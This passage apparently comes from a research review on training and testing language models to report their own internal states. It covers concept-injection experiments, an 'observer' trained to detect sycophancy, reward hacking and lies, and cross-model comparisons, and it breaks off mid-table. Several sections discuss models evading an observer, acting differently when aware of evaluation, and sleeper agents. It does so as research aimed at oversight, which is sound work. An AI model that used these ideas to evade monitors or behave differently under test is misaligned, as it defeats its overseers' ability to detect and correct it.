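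Guo and colleagues looked for computation shared by the model's answers and explanations by copying activations between pairs of questions that had the same hint but different behaviour. They copied one layer and position at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. The two effects correlated 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. These figures are for the answer the model gives with the hint present. The explanation has to state the answer the model gives without the hint, and the effects on that answer were about half as large. They correlated with the effects on the explanation only when the activations came from the question where the hint mattered. The researchers have no explanation for this asymmetry.

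### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling requires the labels to match the model's current behaviour closely throughout training. One result supports this: coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, the same value at which the penalty began to keep behaviour near its starting point.

They then controlled the agreement directly. At every training step they generated new labels, with a chosen share matching the model's current behaviour and the rest random and wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of labels matched. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor by either measure. The model's similarity to the original Qwen stayed near 50% throughout, so agreement with the labels mattered more than closeness to the starting model.

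The threshold shouldn't be treated as a general law. If 60% of labels describe current behaviour and the rest are scattered at random, describing current behaviour still scores best, just as the translator stayed ahead in the thousand scored reports despite the judge's random errors. The collapse must therefore come from what the model learns in training, and it also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The researchers used five times their usual rate for this experiment because, at the usual rate, noisy labels did little harm even when few of them matched current behaviour.

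In another test, they trained Qwen on explanations of how Llama 3.1 8B behaves, while still penalising departures from Qwen's own behaviour. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of questions. Training entirely on Llama's labels cut Qwen's accuracy about itself from 88% to 69%, but the trained model's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted the behaviour of Llama or the original Qwen. Since 53% is well below 70%, this result also suggests that the threshold varies with the set-up.

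This is encouraging for a trainer with imperfect labels, depending on how they are imperfect. Llama's answers are hard for Qwen to compute, so Qwen gains little by trying. A judge who trusts long, fluent answers makes errors that a language model can easily predict, and this experiment gives no evidence that a model trained on that judge's labels would not learn to reproduce those errors.

One result counts against the hypothesis. Across six learning rates, the gap between the two scores was absent at the lowest and widest at the highest, where the model had drifted furthest from its labels. If close agreement produced coupling, the gap should have shrunk. Part of the widening is arithmetic. Let d be the share of questions on which old and current behaviour call for different explanations, and let s and o be the shares of those on which the model's explanation fits current and old behaviour.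 Then

gap = d × (s − o)

More drift raises d, so the gap can grow even if s and o stay the same. But under the hypothesis, coupling should disappear at high drift, and it did not. Guo and colleagues suggest that large updates may cause the network to reuse its existing machinery for answering questions.

Coupling also depended on the size of the trainable correction. With low-rank adapters, it was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and strengthened up to rank 256. Behaviour also drifted with the smaller adapters, so a lack of drift doesn't explain why they produced no coupling.

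Coupling also extended to behaviour that the explanation training had never covered. The researchers taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, such as which label a "sorvian crystal specimen" should get, while training it to explain only its answers to real questions. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on those nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and on new ones 79.8% of the time. A model without the nonsense training predicted these answers no better than chance. When the researchers mixed in dialogues that make models more sycophantic, or examples of blunt refusals, the explanations changed to match the new behaviour. A model trained this way might therefore report side effects of its later training. But the researchers trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so it is unclear whether training on hints would help with anything else.

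### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) covers a much wider range of questions. It adds a new role, the observer, to Qwen3.6 27B. Anyone can pause a conversation and ask the observer what the assistant will do next or why it did something. The assistant never sees these exchanges. The observer and the assistant use the same weights, so in principle the observer can draw on any information the assistant uses.

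In the first training stage, the observer learned from 44,900 examples. In about half, it had to predict a fact about the assistant's response before seeing that response. For the rest, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to behave like a disappointed museum educator, and asked the observer about the response with that instruction removed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and answers after reading the assistant's actual responses.

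The hidden-instruction examples are a doubtful way to teach introspection. The instruction shaped the activations that produced the response, but the observer reads the response without the instruction, so the network's activations differ. The observer has to infer the cause from the text, as an outsider would. In 15.2% of these examples, the answer used as the label also mistakenly quoted a passage from a different response to the same prompt.

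The second stage used reinforcement learning and let the observer reason before answering. On counterfactual questions, the observer estimated the probability p that the assistant would show some behaviour after an edit to the prompt. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is the fraction of ten fresh samples that showed the behaviour, adjusted slightly away from 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, the observer had to pick out the assistant's behaviour from that of four other models. During both stages, the researchers trained the assistant to keep matching its original outputs.

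They tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on. The table gives each method's average AUROC when it answers without reasoning.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation reader | 0.796 |
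| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, cross-trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, cross-trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The counterfactual questions seem to have contributed little to the 0.907, because the first stage alone reached about the same score. The second stage raised the observer's score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about equal to GLM-5.3's 0.822.

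Some of the test sets are small. The reward-hacking test has 40 cases, 20 of each kind, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07. The value-leakage test has 262 cases, but they come from only nine questions. One is how many black spots there are on all living giraffes, and the observer must say whether the estimate would shift if a high answer triggered a donation to a bad cause.

The observer's lead over honesty training shrank when the honesty-trained models also received a prompt that encourages honesty. The best of nine versions then averaged 0.884. The remaining lead came entirely from the value-leakage test, where that version scored 0.767 and the observer scored 0.890. Both averaged about 0.91 on the other four tests.

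### Why did the cross-trained models do worse than an untrained one?

The researchers take the low scores of Inkling-Small and Nemotron as evidence that the observer benefits from privileged access. But GLM-5.3 also had no access to Qwen's internals, and it scored 0.828 without any training on Qwen's behaviour, so lack of access can't explain why the cross-trained models scored below 0.7.

| Test | Cases | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
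|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Lies under pressure | 146 | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | 40 | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| False claims about itself | 400 | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | 262 | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |

(For each cross-trained model, these are the scores of the version with the best average across the five tests in the paper's appendix. Inkling-Small's average there is 0.663, not the 0.684 in the main comparison.)

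In the test of false claims, the assistant says that it is human or that it has run some code, and the question is whether it lied. Anyone who knows that the assistant is an AI that can't run code can answer from the transcript alone, with no knowledge of Qwen's internal states. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, but the cross-trained models failed, scoring between 0.52 and 0.63 at every learning rate the researchers tried.

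The training may have damaged the models' ability to answer such questions, or they may have struggled with the format. The researchers score an answer by the probabilities a model gives to a few permitted words, and they check that these words together receive at least 95% of the total probability. None of Inkling-Small's answers passed this check on the half of the value-leakage test that asks about removing the bet.

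The test of lies under pressure supports the same conclusion. In this test, Qwen gives one answer to a chemistry question in a neutral setting and another when the user mentions building a weapon. Knowing what Qwen believes should help most here, yet all three versions of Inkling-Small did only slightly better than the observer, scoring between 0.825 and 0.851.

So the gap between 0.907 and 0.684 reflects a loss of ordinary competence as well as any effect of privileged access. The gap between the observer and GLM-5.3 doesn't isolate the effect of access, because only the observer had trained on Qwen's behaviour. Scores for Inkling-Small and Nemotron before training would help. A fair test also needs cross-trained models that can still answer questions that any reader of the transcript could answer.

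A side experiment gives a better hint of privileged access. Each method had to predict features of Qwen's response from the prompt alone. The untrained Qwen was right 58% of the time and GLM-5.3 only 48%, although GLM-5.3 is the more capable model. The observer reached 63% and an activation reader 71%. Qwen could have beaten GLM-5.3 by simulating its own response, but it could also have been familiar with how it usually responds, which GLM-5.3 had no chance to learn.

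Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the assistant directly became much more informative, as AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. Every other baseline also improved on average. The researchers can't say whether the assistant became better at self-report or just behaved in ways that are easier to detect. Its responses became shorter, and only 70% of the behaviour-prediction labels still described them. The researchers advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, since it could learn to evade the observer.

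### Predicting behaviour found in real conversations

The counterfactual questions for the observer came from a pipeline called CHIVE, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present in *Would This Change Your Answer?* In earlier experiments, researchers mostly planted a known cue, such as a suggested answer, whereas CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for its cause.

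In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and got the range of its results wrong in 26 of 30 responses. An AI investigator tried different edits to the prompt, and when it renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat "min" and "max" as the limits of the results. Such investigations produce claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

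Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim and estimated the chance that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in prose; or a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them.

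The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch streamer called xqc, whom the user had not mentioned, after copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the tool, Opus had noticed where the name came from.

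These tools have helped researchers find secrets planted by narrow fine-tuning, which show up as concepts that don't belong in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually already visible in the prompt, so naming it adds little. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore does not cover such tools.

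They then trained models to judge claims about their own behaviour with a single "Yes" or "No". The training generalised well to new investigations, including conversations from a source not used in training, where Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. It also generalised to planted opinions in the Reddit task. Before training, Qwen3 8B answered "Yes" whether or not the user's opinion had changed its verdict. After training, it answered "Yes" in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of cases where it had not. Qwen3.5 397B remained cautious, answering "Yes" in 11% and 0% of these cases, respectively.

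Teaching the models to write full explanations worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A model can therefore learn to judge proposed causes without learning to identify the right one itself.

For the cross-training test, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained copies matched Opus or came close, so the models were competent at predicting each other. This makes the test fairer than the one with the observer. Knowing how the model tends to behave and reading the transcript well seem to be enough for these claims.

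### What would reconcile the results?

| Study | What the model has to report | Outside comparison | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short response | Another model, same records | Yes on simple tasks, no on sycophancy |
| Guo and colleagues | Its answer without a cue | A fresh copy of the same model, trained on the new behaviour | Yes |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Whether the assistant lied, cheated or gave way | Two other models, same data | Unclear, because the outsiders did badly on easy questions |
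| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change a long response | Another model, same claims | No |

The pattern in the table fits self-simulation. In the hint task, the hidden fact is one letter, and the network can compute it in the same pass that reads the question. To judge the claim about randomNum the same way, a model would have to compute what it would write over many sentences, then reduce the result to "Yes" or "No". If it can't do this in one pass, it has to rely on general knowledge of its habits, which a cross-trained model can learn equally well.

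Karvonen and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that the effect is fragile. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when users pushed an opinion, while *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found one in the hint setting with the same two models as CHIVE. The second is that a model must learn how the target generally behaves before any private signal can improve its accuracy. It learns this quickly in a narrow task, but may need more data than CHIVE provided to learn it across thousands of different behaviours.

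Adapter size might matter too. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with rank-64 adapters, and Guo and colleagues saw no coupling in the same model at rank 80 or below.

Drift is a less likely explanation. If training changes a model's behaviour and the model reports its new behaviour, scoring it on the original model's behaviour will understate how accurate its self-reports are. But when Karvonen and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept Qwen almost unchanged, its scores did not improve.

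One experiment could separate most of these possibilities. It would train the same two models with several adapter ranks and amounts of data, on behaviours ranging from a single letter to a full page. It would score only the cases where the two models behave differently, because when they behave alike, each can predict the other by reporting its own behaviour. If the models' advantage at predicting themselves faded as responses grew longer, self-simulation would be the best explanation. If the advantage appeared only with more data or larger adapters, the CHIVE result would reflect too little training.

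### States that no sampled output reveals

Every label in these experiments comes from the model's behaviour. If two different internal states lead to the same distribution of outputs on every input the trainer can run, the labels will be the same for both. Training on those labels therefore cannot favour a true report of which state the model is in over a false one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the schoolbook method, but the model used a different one. As long as both methods give correct sums, changing the numbers won't show which one the network used. A trainer could therefore reward the model for predicting its answers perfectly and never correct its description of how it gets them.

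Other states do affect behaviour, but editing the prompt can't cleanly isolate their effect. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, without writing this down. A trainer could remove whatever makes the prompt look like a test, but that also changes the task, and the model may still be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues give whether a model is silently aware of being evaluated as an example of a question with no available ground truth. They see their own benchmark, where answers can be checked, as a useful stand-in for such questions, because a method that fails on it deserves less trust when answers can't be checked.

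Sleeper agents present a simpler problem, because the revealing input exists and the trainer doesn't know to try it.

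## Can changing an internal state show whether the report depends on it?

When no output can reveal an internal state, a researcher with access to the model's activations can set the state directly. Suppose a model's stated confidence rises and falls with a probe's reading. Both might depend on the wording of the question, and more examples would not help if the wording and the state always change together. The researcher can instead keep the conversation the same, change the activations, and ask again. If the report changes, the new activations caused the change. Tang and colleagues exposed causal bypass this way, and the swaps that shifted Gemma's confidence ratings relied on the same logic.

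A changed report doesn't show that the model detected the change to its internal state. The new activations might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question or to produce a particular word. They might also garble its writing, so that it could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Most of the effort in these experiments goes into ruling out these other explanations.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

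The best-known method is concept injection, which Lindsey used on nine Claude models from 2025 or before. It has four steps:

1. Derive a vector. The researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records the activations at one layer just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average for the same prompt with other words. The difference, v, stands for bread.
2. Choose a layer and a strength. During the test, the activations h at that layer become h + αv. If α is too small, the model notices nothing, and if it is too large, the model rambles about bread or writes gibberish. In Claude Opus 4.1, a layer about two thirds of the way through the network worked best.
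3. Ask. The prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into the network, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues through the reply.
4. Run control trials, which have the same text but no injection.

The control trials matter because a model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection. A fair score is therefore

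P(says yes | injection) − P(says yes | no injection)

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported a thought and named it correctly. The report also had to come before the model wrote the injected word. In one failure, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought, which any reader could have inferred from that sentence.

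At the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The same injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Lindsey also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about bread. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

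The explanation in the prompt seems to have helped a lot. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. But only 2 of its 50 answers under injection suggested that it recognised the concept.

### Removing the injection before the question

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection is still active while the model answers, so it might affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model, processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The injection could affect the answer only through the intermediate results that a transformer stores for text it has already processed and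 uses later. Because the wording was fixed, the model had written nothing odd that could reveal the injection.

With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Filler text of the same length made little difference with this wording of the question.

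They also looked for the signal inside the network with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if the network ended there. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. A trainer who saw only the model's answer, "no," would have concluded that the model had not detected the injection.

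This design shows that a report can depend on a state from earlier in the conversation. A useful answer to "Why did you change that line?" must also depend on an earlier state, because the relevant state existed before anyone asked.

However, a report can depend on an internal state and still be inaccurate. Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was right 75.2% of the time without the explanatory document and 37.9% with it. Since guessing gives 50%, with the document the injection must have made the model less likely to answer "yes", even though "yes" was the correct answer. In Qwen, the injection hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing questions unrelated to introspection, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection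 did.

### Does the model know what was injected?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models notice that something is odd without knowing what it is. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

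On this account, steering produces the correct names. The vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has to name a thought will sometimes say it without having recognised anything. Two further experiments fit this account. Correct naming dropped sharply when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer. The model also took longer to name the right concept than to guess a wrong one, as if the steering took time to override the default answer.

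In another experiment, they made the model appear to have said the concept word, such as "Bread", just before the question. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. They conclude that naming and detection use separate mechanisms. But a visible clue would help with naming even if the model had a faint internal sense of the concept. The experiment therefore shows that naming can use outside information, but not that the internal signal lacks content. The wrong guesses are also limited evidence, because they come only from trials in which naming failed.

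Some of the apparent detection may come from a readiness to agree. At many layers, the models were as willing to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a setting where this did not happen, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often than that, so a readiness to agree cannot explain all of its reports.

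*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that naming an injected concept can involve more than steering. The study showed models that process both images and text a blank grey image, injected a concept as they answered, and asked what they saw, whether they detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. It then repeated the injection with a prompt that did not mention thoughts and asked only for the first word that came to mind. If steering alone produced the correct names, they should have appeared about as often with both prompts.

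| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the exact concept | Named it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about thoughts. Qwen3-VL 8B fits Lederman and Mahowald's account well, because it detected most injections but could hardly name any. Gemma's result counts against applying that account to every model, though the comparison is sensitive to how the prompts are worded. Each prompt makes some default words likely, and the injected concept has to become more likely than those words to be named. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3 235B gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to name a word and about 2% when asked for the first word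 that comes to mind.

The difference matters a lot to a trainer. An alarm that signals only that something is unusual could prompt an overseer to look more closely, but it could not show whether the coding assistant had been trying to fix a bug or to get past a test.

### Components that let a report through

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes two stages by which an injection leads to a report in Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No". Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress the same gates. Naming the concept relies largely on other, later parts of the network, which supports the idea that detection and naming are separate.

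The same study tests whether the injected vectors simply push Gemma towards answering "yes". For concepts that Gemma usually detects, a vector and its opposite both caused a detection in 23.3% of the pairs tested, which could not happen if a single direction controlled the answer.

The ability to tell injected trials from controls appears without any training on injections. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, lacked it until preference training, in which the model learns to favour one response over another. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone did not produce the ability, and neither did preference training with the labels shuffled. No particular subject in the training data was necessary. The ability's source is still unclear, but it must have developed for some purpose other than detecting injections.

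Zou and colleagues gave three smaller models a task that can be scored without a judge to interpret free text. The prompt lists ten words, the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with that word's position or "none". Gemma 3 12B located 66% of injections and answered "none" on 88% of trials with no injection, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

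In each model, the researchers identified 32 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that affect whether the model reports a position, and called them gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer help choose which position it reports. In Gemma, resetting the gate heads to their values from a clean run raised "none" answers on injected trials from 24% to 81%. When the researchers also supplied the router heads' output from an injected run, "none" still made up 74% of answers, so the network can hold information about the location and still report nothing. They then combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. Gemma named the position from the router heads' run in 40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in 5%.

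Zou and colleagues also argue that the models were responding to something particular about the concepts rather than using a general anomaly detector, because random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than clean runs did. But they had screened the vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, and they did not screen the random vectors. Unscreened concepts would make a fairer comparison. A detector that responds only to certain vectors may also be unable to tell them apart. The location task does show that a model can report more than the presence of a disturbance, because the answer includes where it happened.

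### Why correct reports can be missing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. In each test, Ferrara altered part of the network's computation during an ordinary benchmark question, for example by replacing or rescaling the activations at one layer, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Ferrara compared the answers with those from sham runs with no alteration, runs with random disturbances, and an observer copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

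Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs but also in 89.5% of sham runs, so the first figure would have been misleading without the second. Qwen2.5 7B never reported a change. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from these two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. The estimates for the other models rest on far fewer pairs, partly because some models often failed to answer in the required format.

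The activations still contained information about the alteration. A probe at the altered layer recognised altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes in deeper layers made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 62% after an alteration and 86% after a sham, so it partly distinguished the two (AUROC 0.647).

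These results do not contradict Lindsey's, because the models and the alterations were different. Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to concepts, so the models had nothing to name, and Lindsey had already found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors less often than concepts. Ferrara ran only the weakest of three planned observers, but a stronger one would not change the conclusion, because no model beat chance.

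Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues investigated why Gemma's correct reports disappeared. In 34.7% of trials with a plain grey image, Gemma detected the concept, named it and did not claim to see it. That share fell to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object. Prompt changes had similarly large effects. Correct reports fell to 0% when the question about injected thoughts came before the question about what the model saw.

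To find out whether the concept was still available, they added a second vector, in a later layer, that pushes Gemma towards reporting an injection. With the reordered prompt, correct reports rose to 38.7%, so the concept had been available but Gemma had not reported it. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the same vector raised "yes" answers to 39%, but correct reports stayed at 2.7%. In about half of those trials, Gemma named the injected concept but listed it as something it saw in the image.

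With the standard prompt, the push mainly caused false alarms. These occurred in 83% of trials without an injection, and the thoughts Gemma reported included "apple". Simply rewarding models for reporting more internal events might produce any of these results. Chat training may also suppress true reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts, which would make a denial weak evidence that no thought is present.

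### Ratings that respond to steering but miss the earlier state

Trainers may prefer that a model report its state as a number rather than a yes or no. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether a model's ratings of its own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity depend on the states that their probes measure. They asked for a rating from 0 to 9 while steering the model along the matching probe's direction. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average change between low and high steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state.

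The steering was active while the model answered, so this result shows only that the rating depends on the state at that moment. By then, the question had already shifted the probe's reading so far that most of what the researchers wanted to measure was gone. Readings on consecutive turns with no rating question correlated at 0.50. After a rating question, the correlation between the reading and what it would otherwise have been was 0.12.

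The ratings also failed to track the probes' readings over the course of a conversation. Over ten turns, the models' average ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probes' readings before each question fell.

The ratings also don't isolate individual states. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for wellbeing. The probes are imperfect and may measure the tone of the text rather than a separate state, but they passed tests that didn't involve ratings. The rating seems to reflect several related signals and does little to distinguish them. Ratings from larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no more specific.

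A trainer who wants to reward accurate ratings could score them against a probe reading taken after the question, but the model may then learn to report a state that exists only because someone asked. The probe may even be detecting the number the model is about to give, since the reading and the number come from the same computation. A reading taken before the question is arguably a better target, but the rating is barely linked to the state at that point, and the model may find it easier to predict the reading from the conversation.

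A better test, based on Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design, could be to steer the model during an earlier exchange, remove the steering, and then ask for the rating. If the rating still changed, it would depend on the model's state before the question. Confidence ratings may be more likely to pass this test than mood ratings, because swapping the activations stored after an answer, before any request for a rating, did shift Gemma's confidence.

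### What an injected state cannot show

An injection shows that a report can respond to a change in the model's activations. It doesn't show that the report depends on the model's internal state in an ordinary conversation, where the same report might come from the wording of the question or from a habit learned in training.

Injected states can also be very unlike natural ones. Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as large as the activations they changed. A vector made from "Tell me about bread" may carry meanings for the model besides bread, and such a vector does not occur in training or normal use. A model's failure to detect an injection also does not show that it cannot report its natural states, because it might still report its ordinary uncertainty by a route that the injection did not affect.

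One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use because its question does not mention injections. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researcher replaces its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the model is then asked whether it meant to say that, it usually calls the word an accident. If the researcher injects the concept of bread while the model reads the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepts the word as intended. Injecting the concept after the forced answer does not have this effect. So the model's report of its intention depends partly on its earlier activations.

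The accepted report is still false, since the researcher chose the word, and the model also makes up a reason for having thought of bread. The injection changed the state that the model uses for its report, but not who chose the word.

Swapping states that arose naturally would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could take one run in which the coding assistant changed a line to fix a bug and another in which it changed the line to get past a test, then copy activations from one to the other while keeping the text the same. If the explanation changed to match the copied activations, that would be much better evidence that such explanations are grounded. But to choose the two runs, the researcher would already have to know what the assistant was trying to do in each.

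## Can trainers supply true labels for internal states?

Trainers cannot yet determine what a coding assistant was trying to do when it changed a line, but they can measure some of a model's internal states with interpretability tools and create others through training. In both cases, they can write a report they have reason to think is correct and train the model to give it, without relying on a judge who sees only the transcript. The quality of the labels then depends on the tool, or on how well the trainer knows what state the training produced.

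### Training on what interpretability tools find

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the first approach. (This team is separate from those behind *ConfTuner* and *Spilling the Beans*.) They trained "explainer" models to answer three types of question about a target model:

- A feature question asks which inputs activate a given direction in the activations of one layer.
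- A patching question asks how the output would change if activations from another input replaced those at one position. For "Paris is the capital of", the researchers copied in activations from "Rome is the capital of", ran the target, and recorded whether its answer changed and to what.
- A removal question asks how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "The answer is B". The researchers ran the target again without the hint.

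The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has about 131,000 directions per layer. The activation of direction v at word t of text x is a(x, t) = h(x, t) · v, where h holds the layer's activations. This is large when h points along v. The ideal label is the description e that best allows someone to predict where the feature will be active:

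e* = argmax over e of E[ corr( a(x, t), â(x, t, e) ) ]

Here â is the prediction of a "simulator" model that reads the text and the description but not the activations. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models had described features based on texts that activate them.

All three types of question use the same loss:

L = −E[ log p( T(M, q) | q ) ]

T(M, q) is the tool's answer to question q about target M, and p is the probability that the explainer assigns to that answer. The target stays frozen, so a "self-explaining" model is a fine-tuned copy describing the original. For feature and patching questions, the researchers also insert the vector into the explainer's input in place of a word, so the explainer describes a state that the question supplies. By contrast, an assistant that says "I am sure" would have to find the relevant state in its own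 running computation.

The table gives the results for features of Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model compared descriptions of new features with the catalogue's descriptions. The simulator scores are correlations between predicted and actual activation, multiplied by 100. Full activations come from ordinary web text and were not in the training data.

| Explainer | New features, judge | New features, simulator | Full activations, simulator |
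|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned first | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

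The target explained its own features much better than Qwen did, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, did equally well. Its activations on the same text have a 97% similarity to the target's, compared with 85% for the Instruct version and 0.1% for Qwen. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, a copy of it scored 43.5 with the judge, while its chat-trained relative scored 57.1. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from shared representations. A vector from Llama 3.1 represents nearly the same thing in Llama 3, so either model can describe it without examining itself.

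The results for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its activations differ in size from the target's, so it needs an extra layer to translate the target's vectors. Training that layer beforehand to match the two models' activations raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen's translation layer started from random values, so its score of 21.1 may understate how well an outside model could do.

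Shared representations still help a trainer by reducing the number of labels needed. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, less than 1% of the training set, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached only 24–66%.

### Can a model predict the effect of a patch without seeing it?

For the other two types of question, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each explained both itself and the other model. The figures are the percentages of explanations that exactly matched the label.

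| Target | Question | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
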